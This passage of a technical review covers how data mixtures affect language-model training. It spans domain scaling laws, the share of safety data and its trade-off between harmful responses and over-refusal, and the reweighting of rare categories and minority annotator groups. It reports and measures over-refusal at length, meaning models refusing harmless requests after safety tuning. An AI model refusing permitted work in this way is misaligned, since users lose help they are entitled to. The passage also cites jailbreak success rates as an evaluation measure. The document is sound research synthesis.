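Here $s_k$ is domain $k$'s share of the tokens, so $s_k D$ is its number of tokens. $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The new constant $\gamma_k$ is positive if domain $k$ helps the benchmark more than average data and negative if it helps less. Collecting the powers of $D$ gives a total exponent of $\beta + \sum_k \gamma_k s_k$, so in this law the shares determine how quickly the loss falls as the amount of data grows.

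Removing code from a full pretraining mix lowered the exponent on a programming benchmark from 0.45 to 0.18. At these exponents, ten times as much data divides the reducible part of the loss by 2.8 with code in the mix, but by only 1.5 without it.

Hamidieh and colleagues fitted the law to 52 existing open models, so its constants reflect correlations. To test it, they trained small models of two sizes on the mixes it predicted would be best and worst for each of three benchmarks. The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst in all six cases. The predictions were less reliable against an equal mix of all domains, which beat the predicted best mix in one case and lost to the predicted worst in another.

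They say it remains open whether the same combinations help in SFT or reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues' table weakly suggests that in SFT, too, composition affects how much scores improve as the dataset grows. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the math score rose by 36.4 points with math data alone and by 32.7 with mixed data.

### When share matters, and when it doesn't

A short calculation helps explain why the results differ so much. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the average loss on category $k$, and $w_k$ its weight. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the whole mix changes the loss on category $j$ by about

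$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \sum_k w_k \langle g_k, g_j \rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_k, g_j \rangle$ is positive when the two categories push the parameters in similar directions. The term with $k=j$ is the effect of the category's own data, and the other terms are transfer. If transfer is strong, changing $w_j$ makes little difference, because any weight the category loses goes to others that also help. If transfer is near zero, progress at each step is proportional to the category's own weight. If transfer is negative, training on the other categories reduces performance on this one.

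Yang, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing shares with the total fixed by training on two mixes of 6,000 problems each. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over three runs, when they sampled problems in proportion to the mix.

| Domain | Problems, equal mix | Problems, unequal mix | Example test | Score, equal mix | Score, unequal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1,000 | 1,500 | MATH500 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
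| Tables | 1,000 | 500 | HiTab | 54.5 | 47.6 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 500 | CruxEval-O | 34.8 | 38.8 |
| Logic | 1,000 | 1,000 | Zebra puzzles | 24.9 | 12.0 |

Halving the number of table problems lowered the table score by seven points, while adding 50% more math problems raised the math score by about one. But the simulation score rose with half as much simulation data, and the puzzle score halved even though the amount of logic data stayed the same. Both of those scores varied by five or six points between runs, so noise may explain part of these changes, but the other data in the mix probably matters too.

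The calculation describes only one small training step and misses some effects. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that gradients from math data agreed only weakly with those from other domains, or even conflicted with them. They sampled more from domains whose gradients agreed with the rest, and therefore less from math, yet a Llama model's score on the math benchmark MATH500 rose from 41.9 to 46.9.

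A category's share of the data matters most when the amount of training is fixed and the ability depends on examples from that category, as with tables or chat quality. The number of examples matters most when the model is still learning something new from each one, as with math in SFT. A small share then does little harm, provided the model still sees enough examples and doesn't later forget what it learned from them. Share and number both matter less when pretraining has already taught most of the ability, as with basic math and simple programming, because training on other tasks can then improve it too. Competition problems and logic puzzles still need their own examples.

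## How much of the data should be about safety?

No single percentage of safety data works across models. A few hundred safety examples can greatly reduce harmful responses, but too many make a model refuse harmless requests. Adding general data tends to reduce these refusals but raise the rate of harmful responses. Studies that recommend very different mixes mostly agree about this trade-off, but not all of them measured both effects.

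### The 5% rule of thumb

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Most of the safety examples were refusals written by GPT-3.5. They trained three models with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B trained without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its responses became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the data). General benchmark scores barely changed. But with 2,000 safety examples (9.1%), the model showed "exaggerated safety" on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data had too few harmless requests that resemble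 harmful ones.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still cites this study for the rule that about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The study only weakly supports such a precise rule, because its main measure was an average harm score, not the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and it didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Safety examples that phrased requests as questions ("How do I break into a house?") also reduced harm less than examples that phrased the same requests as instructions.

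Bianchi and colleagues also didn't know whether larger models would need more safety examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) later reported that Meta's 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. No single percentage therefore suits all models, even within a family that shares a training recipe.

A safety share of about 10% does not always cause trouble. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta mixed up to about 100,000 safety examples into a fixed set of 900,000 helpfulness examples during RLHF. The report concludes that safety training does not noticeably reduce helpfulness when there is enough helpfulness data, but this conclusion is based on a reward model's helpfulness scores, which do not directly measure over-refusal.

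### Adding general data to safety data

More recent studies often start from a model that can already chat or reason, then train it mostly on safety data. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, with and without adding 100 answers to harmless requests. They repeated this for three styles of reasoning in the safety examples.

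| Training data | Harmful response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 safety examples | 1.3–2.0% | up to 54.7% |
| 1,000 safety and 100 harmless examples | 4.0–7.3% | 6.7–12.0% |

The 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model modestly less safe. On 50 questions under three conditions, harmful responses rose from two or three to between six and eleven. Over-refusal may fall less outside this test, because the harmless training examples and the 150 over-refusal prompts, though different, both came from XSTest and had the same style.

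Safety made up 91% of this mix, ten times the share at which Bianchi and colleagues saw widespread over-refusal. The model had already learned to be helpful, and 100 examples may have been enough to preserve that. Similarly, a few hundred math examples preserved math ability in Dong and colleagues' two-stage training.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mixed a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, which lowered safety's share from 50% to 17%. With more general data, the models kept more of their general abilities but gained less in safety.

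They also compared safety data alone with a mix containing 12,000 general examples, using both SFT and DPO. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that succeeded on the WildJailbreak benchmark, and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model and method | Harmful, before | Harmful, safety only | Harmful, mixed | MMLU, before | MMLU, safety only | MMLU, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 40.1 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
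| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 40.1 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 18.3 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 18.3 | 6.5 | 21.2 | 54.5 | 11.8 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 56.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 56.7 | 0.1 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 0.2 | 53.0 |

General data raised the harmful response rate in every row. With DPO, it even left Llama slightly less safe on this test than before any safety training. But with safety data alone, Llama and Mistral scored far below the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, probably because they were refusing to answer or ignoring the answer format, not because they had forgotten facts. Mou and colleagues found frequent refusals of harmless instructions when they read the outputs, but they didn't measure over-refusal.

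They also tested three sources of general data. LIMA, a small set of carefully written answers, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability, while OpenOrca, a large set of GPT-4 answers, gave the smallest gain and loss. But the mix changed along with the source. LIMA has only 1,030 examples, and they drew 10,000 from OpenOrca, so safety data made up about 80% of the mix with LIMA and 29% with OpenOrca.

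The training method mattered as much as the data mix. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA on safety data alone, its harmful response rate fell to 0.5% and its MMLU score dropped by just one point.

### Manacá: three rounds and a scan

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe in unusual detail how they chose a safety mix for a 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. After general SFT, the model refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests, so they ran a separate SFT stage with LoRA. Its data combined refusals, helpful answers to harmless or sensitive requests, and general examples.

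In the first of three rounds (v2), they increased the harmful requests from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but kept the general data at 200 examples. General data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. They then changed the other parts of the mix.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful | General | General share | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal |
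|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Restoring the general share in v3 halved over-refusal. The model still refused some requests, such as those for advice on helping a friend in crisis, so v4 added helpful examples, partly by repeating those about crises. Over-refusal halved again, although the general share hardly changed.

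Menezes and colleagues then trained six models, each with a different share of general data, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed. The example counts below are calculated from these shares, and the over-refusal figure at 30% is calculated from a published score that combines the two measures.

| General share | General examples | Refusals' share | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
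|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 76% | 16 (100%) | 11 (32.4%) |
| 20% | about 450 | 68% | 16 (100%) | between 5 and 11 |
| 30% | about 780 | 59% | 16 (100%) | 5 (14.7%) |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 51% | 15 (93.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 42% | 14 (87.5%) | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 34% | 15 (93.8%) | 4 (11.8%) |

Over-refusal fell as the share of general data rose to 50%, then increased at 60%. The fall is probably real, but the increase was only two prompts and may be noise. The v4 model, which had almost the same mix as the 50% run, gives a rough estimate of that noise. It refused four harmless requests and the 50% run refused two, a difference as large as the increase at 60%.

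The safety column is even less informative, because a model that refuses 16 of 16 harmful requests could have a true refusal rate of around 80%. Menezes and colleagues recommend a 40% general share for this model but call the result exploratory, since they ran each mix only once and don't know whether the same curve would appear at another model size.

The scan also can't show whether the share of general data or the number of general examples matters, because both rose together. The type of harmless data clearly matters too. The v2 model and the 10% run were trained on the same refusals and almost the same share of general data, but the 10% run had 135 more helpful examples and refused 11 harmless prompts, while v2 refused 17.

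In a later test on larger sets, v4 refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. A manual check found only one truly harmful response.

### A case against mixing

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) recommended nearly the opposite in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They built Egida, a dataset of 2,949 dangerous requests combined with jailbreak templates, and used it to train four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models with DPO. In each pair, the preferred response was a safe answer from another model, and the rejected one was an unsafe answer from the model being trained.

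Training on safety pairs alone lowered jailbreak success by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics and attack styles absent from training, and for most models the first 2,000 pairs produced most of this reduction. The researchers then mixed in general preference pairs in steps of 25 percentage points. Models trained on any of these mixes were less safe than models trained on safety pairs alone, so the researchers advise dataset creators not to mix the two.

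The table compares this result with the other ratio experiments. "Harmful" means the harmful response rate unless the cell says otherwise.

| Study | Model and method | Held fixed | Changed | Harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, SFT with LoRA | 20,000 general examples | 0 to 2,000 safety examples | Average harm score fell | Over 50% at 2,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B reasoning model, SFT | 1,000 safety examples | 0 to 100 harmless examples | 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3% | Up to 54.7%, to 6.7–12.0% |
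| Mou and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 4,000 safety examples | 0 to 12,000 general examples | 0.1% to 16.3% | Not measured |
| Mou and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 4,000 safety pairs | 0 to 12,000 general pairs | 16.0% to 30.0% | Not measured |
| Menezes and colleagues | Manacá 1.7B, SFT with LoRA | 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful examples | 10% to 50% general data | 0% to 12.5% not refused | 32.4% to 5.9% |
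| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Four chat models, 7B to 72B, DPO | Total pairs in one comparison, safety pairs in another | 0% to 75% general data | Rose in every mix | Not measured for mixes |

### Why the recommendations conflict

Mou and colleagues found that general data weakened safety under both SFT and DPO, so the main explanation can't be that general data helps in SFT and hurts in DPO. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) also shows the trade-off within DPO. Training on harmlessness data alone gave 90.4% harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 35.9%, while training on helpfulness data alone gave 38.5% and 77.2%.

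When the researchers trained on both datasets in sequence, 56.5% of responses were harmless if the helpfulness data came last, and 75.1% were harmless if the harmlessness data came last. The percentage of safety data in the whole dataset therefore leaves out an important factor, the order of training.

Differences in what the studies held fixed may not fully explain their different results. With a fixed total, general pairs replace safety pairs, which should weaken safety. But the mixes still did worse when Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared them by number of safety pairs. The harmful response rate also rose in the SFT studies that added general data while keeping the number of safety examples fixed, though Manacá's rise is within the noise.

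Simple dilution can't easily explain these results. Suppose the data has $N$ examples, $n_s$ of them about safety, and each training step uses $B$ examples. One pass takes $N/B$ steps, and safety has a weight of $n_s/N$ in each. By the small-step calculation for task types, the total push from the safety examples is then proportional to

$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{n_s}{N} = \frac{n_s}{B}$$

To a first approximation, adding general examples reduces safety by pushing the model toward answering, not by weakening the push from the safety examples. This approximation is rough because gradients change during training, but it suggests that the number and content of the general examples matter more than the percentage of safety examples.

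The best explanation for the conflict is that not all the studies measured how general data affects over-refusal. In the two that did, over-refusal fell by at least 26 percentage points in the most over-cautious models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal only in models trained without general data, so their advice against mixing considers the drawback of general data but not its main benefit.

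Their advice may still be reasonable for a short DPO run on a finished chat model. Three of their four models refused only slightly more harmless prompts after training on up to about 6,500 safety pairs. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, refused more than 20% of harmless prompts after nearly 4,000 pairs. In a separate run with 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of one set of harmless prompts and 70% of a harder set.

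The effect of a given share of safety data can also depend on other training settings. Mou and colleagues ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with only safety pairs, as did Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues with a similar number of pairs. In the first study, the model's MMLU score collapsed, while in the second, its refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed stable. The first study used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ten times higher than the second. This probably explains part of the difference, though the data and tests also differed.

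### When more safety data stops helping

Adding safety data doesn't always make a model safer, even if over-refusal is acceptable. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added varying amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples. As they added more, safety did not improve consistently, and general ability tended to fall. Safety improved and then leveled off for requests with harmful intent but no explicit harmful content. It kept improving for requests with explicit harmful content, such as slurs, and Tan and colleagues attribute this to the model still lacking relevant knowledge.

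A Llama 3 model trained with one method on 14,000 safety examples, about 5% of the data, scored 0.90 on real-world harmful requests, compared with 0.78 for ordinary DPO with 60,000. The method also used a chosen balance of harm types and changed the DPO loss to focus on key parts of each response, so the smaller number of examples doesn't fully explain the higher score.

Adding more safety data can also make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) studied how to keep chat models safe while fine-tuning them on tasks such as math. A mixing ratio of 0.1 worked best. As the ratio approached 0.3, Llama 3's harmful response rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1% when the task was grade-school math. The researchers suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries, but they don't test this. *DataRx* (2026) also reports cases in which more safety data raised the success rate of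 attacks, though the effect depended on the safety dataset.

### What the safety examples teach

The form of the safety responses can matter as much as the share of safety data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 general and 256 safety examples, a safety share of 20%, and varied only the form of the safety responses. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests and on XSTest's harmless prompts, where partial refusals also count as over-refusal.

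| Safety response | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and explanation | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 52% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 29% |
| Explanation that names the specific request | 4% | 5% | 20% |

At the same share of safety data, over-refusal ranged from 20% to 61%, with only a small increase in harmful responses. Kim and Kim argue that a model learns to react to risky-sounding words when it is trained on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and learns to focus on what is wrong with the request when it is trained on explanations. They report the same trend with larger safety datasets.

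*Think Before Refusal* (2025) found something similar with Llama 2 7B. As the researchers raised the proportion of safety responses that reflect on the request before answering, over-refusal fell steadily and safety stayed about the same.

Training a model on bare refusals can fail to make it safer. When Zhang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed refusal with no reasoning, its harmful response rate stayed at 63.3% and its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. Training on the same number of examples with short reasoning cut the harmful response rate to 7.3%. The result depends on the model, though. Training Qwen3-14B on the fixed refusal cut its harmful response rate from 60.0% to 1.3% but badly damaged its coding.

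The share of safety data therefore seems mainly to change how readily a model refuses anything that looks risky. A model that refuses more readily answers fewer harmful requests but also rejects more harmless ones. Better examples can help it tell the two apart, which can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

### Is there a percentage that works across models?

The evidence doesn't support a single recommended share. Bianchi and colleagues got good results with safety data at 2% to 5% of the mix, Zhang and colleagues with 91%, and Mou and colleagues with 100% when they used LoRA. The mix favored in the Manacá scan was about half refusals. These results come from different starting models, training stages and methods, so averaging the percentages would be meaningless.

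The best balance also depends on which error does more harm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding harmless examples led to a few more harmful responses per hundred attacks, but in the worst case it prevented more than 40 wrongful refusals per hundred harmless prompts that looked harmful. A developer of a general assistant would probably accept that tradeoff, while one whose model could help someone make a weapon might not.

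A sensible starting point is several hundred to a few thousand varied safety examples, along with harmless requests that resemble them. The developer can then train the actual model with different amounts of general data and measure both harmful responses and over-refusal. Sixteen or 34 prompts are too few for these measurements. A standard comparison of two independent samples needs more than 400 prompts for each mix to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% over-refusal.

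## Do common categories drown out rare ones, and does reweighting help?

Common categories have the most influence early in training, because each category contributes to the model's updates in proportion to its share of the data. Their contribution shrinks as the model learns them, so a rare category can catch up if training lasts long enough. Giving rare examples more weight speeds this up, but the effect can fade if the network trains until it fits all its data. In recent tests on language models, methods that adjust the weights during training raised the score of the weakest category but sometimes lowered the average.

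### How share enters learning

Training moves a model's parameters against the gradient of the total loss, which is a weighted sum over the categories:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\, g_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of category $k$ and $g_k$ is its average gradient. In plain training, a category with 2% of the examples therefore has 2% of the influence on the update if the gradients are equally large.

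In DPO they don't stay equally large. Call the term inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss the margin $m$ of a pair. Differentiating the loss gives the pair's gradient:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\sigma(-m)$ is the factor that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair.

Take 98 common pairs and 2 rare ones, with equally large terms in the brackets and no transfer between the categories. If the common pairs have margin $m_c$ and the rare ones $m_r$, the rare pairs' fraction of the pull is

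$$\frac{2\,\sigma(-m_r)}{98\,\sigma(-m_c) + 2\,\sigma(-m_r)}$$

The table keeps the rare pairs at margin 0 and raises the margin of the common ones.

| Common margin | Factor $\sigma(-m_c)$ | Pull of common pairs | Pull of rare pairs | Rare fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80% |

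The rare pairs' pull stays constant in this table. Their fraction of the total rises only because the common pairs' pull shrinks. So without transfer, the common pairs are learned first but don't weaken the rare ones.

### How long to train

In practice the rare pairs learn too, only more slowly. Suppose that all pairs in a category pull in the same direction and that the optimizer is plain gradient descent. A category's margin then grows at a rate proportional to $n\,\sigma(-m)$, and solving for $m$ gives

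$$m + e^{m} - 1 = c\,n\,t$$

where $t$ is training time and $c$ is a constant. When the common pairs reach margin 4, the rare pairs have reached only about 0.5 and supply about 30% of the pull. They need 49 times as long to reach 4 themselves.

This makes early stopping risky for rare categories. At that point the average loss has fallen by 96%, but the rare category's loss has fallen by only 32%. A developer who watches only the average would probably stop there. One who tracks each category's loss separately would see the problem.

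Real runs will differ from this sketch. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, which should help rare categories catch up sooner. Transfer and the order of the data, such as easy pairs before hard ones, can also help or hurt them. Longer training also has drawbacks, such as the weaker instruction following that O'Neill and colleagues found.

### Four standard remedies

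Resampling repeats examples from rare categories or discards examples from common ones, so that training draws from category $k$ with a chosen probability $q_k$, often $1/K$, instead of its share of the data, $n_k/N$.

Loss weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by the inverse of its category's share $\hat p_k$:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\hat p_{k(i)}}\,\ell_i$$

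Inverse-frequency weighting gives each example a weight of 1 divided by its category's share of the data. Examples from a category with 2% of the data get a weight of 50 and those from one with 98% get 1.02, so both categories count equally in total. But this makes a few rare examples, including any with wrong labels, very influential. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which applies preference training to extracting patients' views from text, uses a gentler formula, $(1-b)/(1-b^{n})$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the category and $b$ is slightly below 1. At $b = 0.999$, an example from a category of 10 gets about 100 times the weight of one from a category of 10,000, compared with 1,000 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

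Logit adjustment is for classifiers. It adds the logarithm of each label's share $p_y$ to the label's score $f_y(x)$ during training:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \tau \log p_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x) + \tau \log p_{y'}}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is usually 1. The added term accounts for how common a label is, so the scores don't need to reflect it, and the developer drops the term when using the classifier. A similar correction works after ordinary training. If 2% of the training examples were harmful and a classifier gives a new request a 10% chance of being harmful, dividing each label's probability by its share of the training examples, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, raises that chance to 84%. This suits a safety filter but is harder to apply to a language model, because the categories in a feedback mix usually describe prompts, not outputs.

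Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights by current performance, not by size:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{k} q_k L_k(\theta), \qquad q_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k q_k = 1$$

In practice, training alternates between updating the model and multiplying each $q_k$ by $e^{\eta L_k}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, then rescaling the weights. The categories that the model handles badly therefore get the most weight, whether they are rare or common. The groups can be based on any label, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses levels of difficulty.

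Group DRO could end up putting most of its weight on the category with the least informative labels, because it gives more weight to categories with high loss. If a category's preference labels are coin flips, no model can get its DPO loss on new pairs below $\log 2$, the value at the start of training.

### Why weights can wear off

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) raised the main objection to reweighting, that its effect can fade as training continues. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had mostly disappeared. They saw the same pattern with BERT, a small language model, on the task of detecting whether two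 sentences mean the same thing.

Weights matter when a model has to make mistakes somewhere, because they determine which mistakes cost most. A network that classifies every training example correctly no longer faces that choice. Its loss still falls as the margins grow, though, so training continues. At a large margin, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $a$ gives

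$$a\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log a)}$$

A weight of 49 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 3.9 from the margin. That is a big change when margins are around 4 but a trivial one when they are around 100. Theorists have proved that when a linear model can separate the data perfectly, the final boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, whatever their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal account for deep networks.

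Discarding examples can move the decision boundary by removing the examples closest to it. Reweighting leaves those examples in place as long as their weights are positive. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing part of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not change them back. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) still describes data selection as "a hard version of data reweighting", since dropping an example sets its weight to zero.

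### What restores the effect

Regularization can keep reweighting effective by stopping the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied shortcuts that work for most examples but fail on a rare group. One task was to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities. Few of the blond people in the data are men, so a network can do well by associating blond hair with women and memorizing the exceptions. With weights that balanced the groups, a small network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group, while large networks that fitted all the training data had worst-group error rates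 above 60%. When Sagawa and colleagues instead cut every group to the size of the smallest, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, despite training on only 3.4% of the data.

They explain this by how much the network has to memorize. A network that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the rare exceptions, which is easy when there are few of them. Removing common examples takes away that advantage. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for a linear classifier on data with many extreme values.

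Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on two image and two text datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The last column gives results with at most weak regularization and no early stopping.

| Method | Best settings | Weak regularization, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
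| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Resampling to balance groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Discarding data to balance groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

Group DRO's lead comes mostly from one text dataset, where it beat the other methods by more than eight points. Discarding data was almost as good on average, took about a seventh of the time per pass, and barely depended on regularization. All the methods needed group labels to choose the best settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points.

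The objection is probably weaker for feedback training than these results suggest. The effect of extreme weights on BERT took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the usual three or four passes. Developers normally train on feedback data for only a few passes. Discarding data is also less attractive for a general assistant than for a hair-color classifier, because the discarded examples may teach other abilities.

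The shortcut problem has a close parallel in safety data, however. Dangerous-sounding words usually signal a harmful request, and harmless requests that contain them are rare exceptions, much like blond men. The over-refusal that Chehbouni and colleagues found may be an example of this problem.

### When people disagree

The categories so far have been types of prompts, and a model can, in principle, learn to answer both math questions and dangerous requests well. But categories can also be groups of people, who may want opposite answers to the same prompt.

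Suppose ten annotators prefer response A to response B and one prefers B. In DPO, with $m$ as the margin in favor of A, the two sides balance when

$$10\,\sigma(-m) = \sigma(m)$$

which gives $m = \log 10 \approx 2.3$. The model settles on a 91% preference for A, and more training doesn't change this. Byrd and Lipton's objection doesn't apply here, since no model can fit both labels. Multiplying the minority's weight by ten would have a lasting effect, but it would only make the model indifferent between A and B.

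*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how a larger group's preferences can drown out a smaller group's, using annotators simulated by GPT-4. When two groups with different preferences were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. Accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

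Their remedy sorts annotators into groups by their choices, fits a reward model $r_u$ to each group $u$, and trains the language model for whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. On one dataset, this method's responses beat the starting model's 60% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for a single reward model trained on data with a ten-to-one group ratio. The majority did about as well under both. With equal groups, the single reward model reached only 52%, so equal numbers alone didn't solve the problem. These win rates are rough because they come from 50 test prompts.

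Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO directly to DPO and a related loss. They also added the group's identity to the prompt, which removes much of the conflict between groups because the model can answer each one differently. In simulations where groups differed only in size, weighting by inverse size did nearly as well as their method. When groups were the same size but had different preferences, the inverse-size weights were equal and so had no effect.

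They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from five countries, and their method improved accuracy for the worst-performing country. If they number the countries in the order they list them, the two that got extra weight were Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, with 712, even though China had only 309, so the smallest group isn't always the one that needs help.

### Tests on language models

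Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, tested balancing across prompt categories in DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter model on combinations of helpfulness, coding and harmlessness datasets. Their method first trains a specialist model on each dataset. It then trains a general model, giving the most weight to the dataset where the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's by the most, so a dataset doesn't get extra weight just because its loss is naturally high. One version of the method changes the loss weights, and the other changes how often each dataset is sampled. The method takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO.

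| Datasets | Test | Sampled by size | Sampled equally | Adaptive weights | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | AlpacaEval | 6.9 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.9 |
| Helpful, coding, harmless | IFEval (instructions) | 38.6 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 43.6 |
| Helpful, coding, harmless | MBPP (code) | 50.0 | 27.7 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Helpful, coding, harmless | Average of five tests | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

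Equal sampling more than doubled the helpfulness score with two datasets but nearly halved a coding score with three, so simple balancing is not a safe default. The adaptive versions avoided both failures. However, these comparisons show little about rare safety data, because nearly every method scored above 95% on harmlessness.

Corrado and colleagues also found a case where increasing the weight on safety data couldn't substitute for drawing more safety examples. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair coding set and treated each copy as a separate task. The version that adjusted weights always drew one eleventh of its examples from the safety data, about 1,136 in one pass, and reached at most 90% non-toxic responses. The version that adjusted sampling drew far more safety pairs and reached almost 100%.

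In reinforcement learning, the effective mix also depends on how many prompts in each task contribute no gradient. Suppose two tasks have equal numbers of prompts, but 60% of one task's prompts and 20% of the other's contribute nothing. The first task then supplies only a third of the useful prompts. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by drawing extra prompts from tasks that lose many this way, until the useful prompts match the intended shares.

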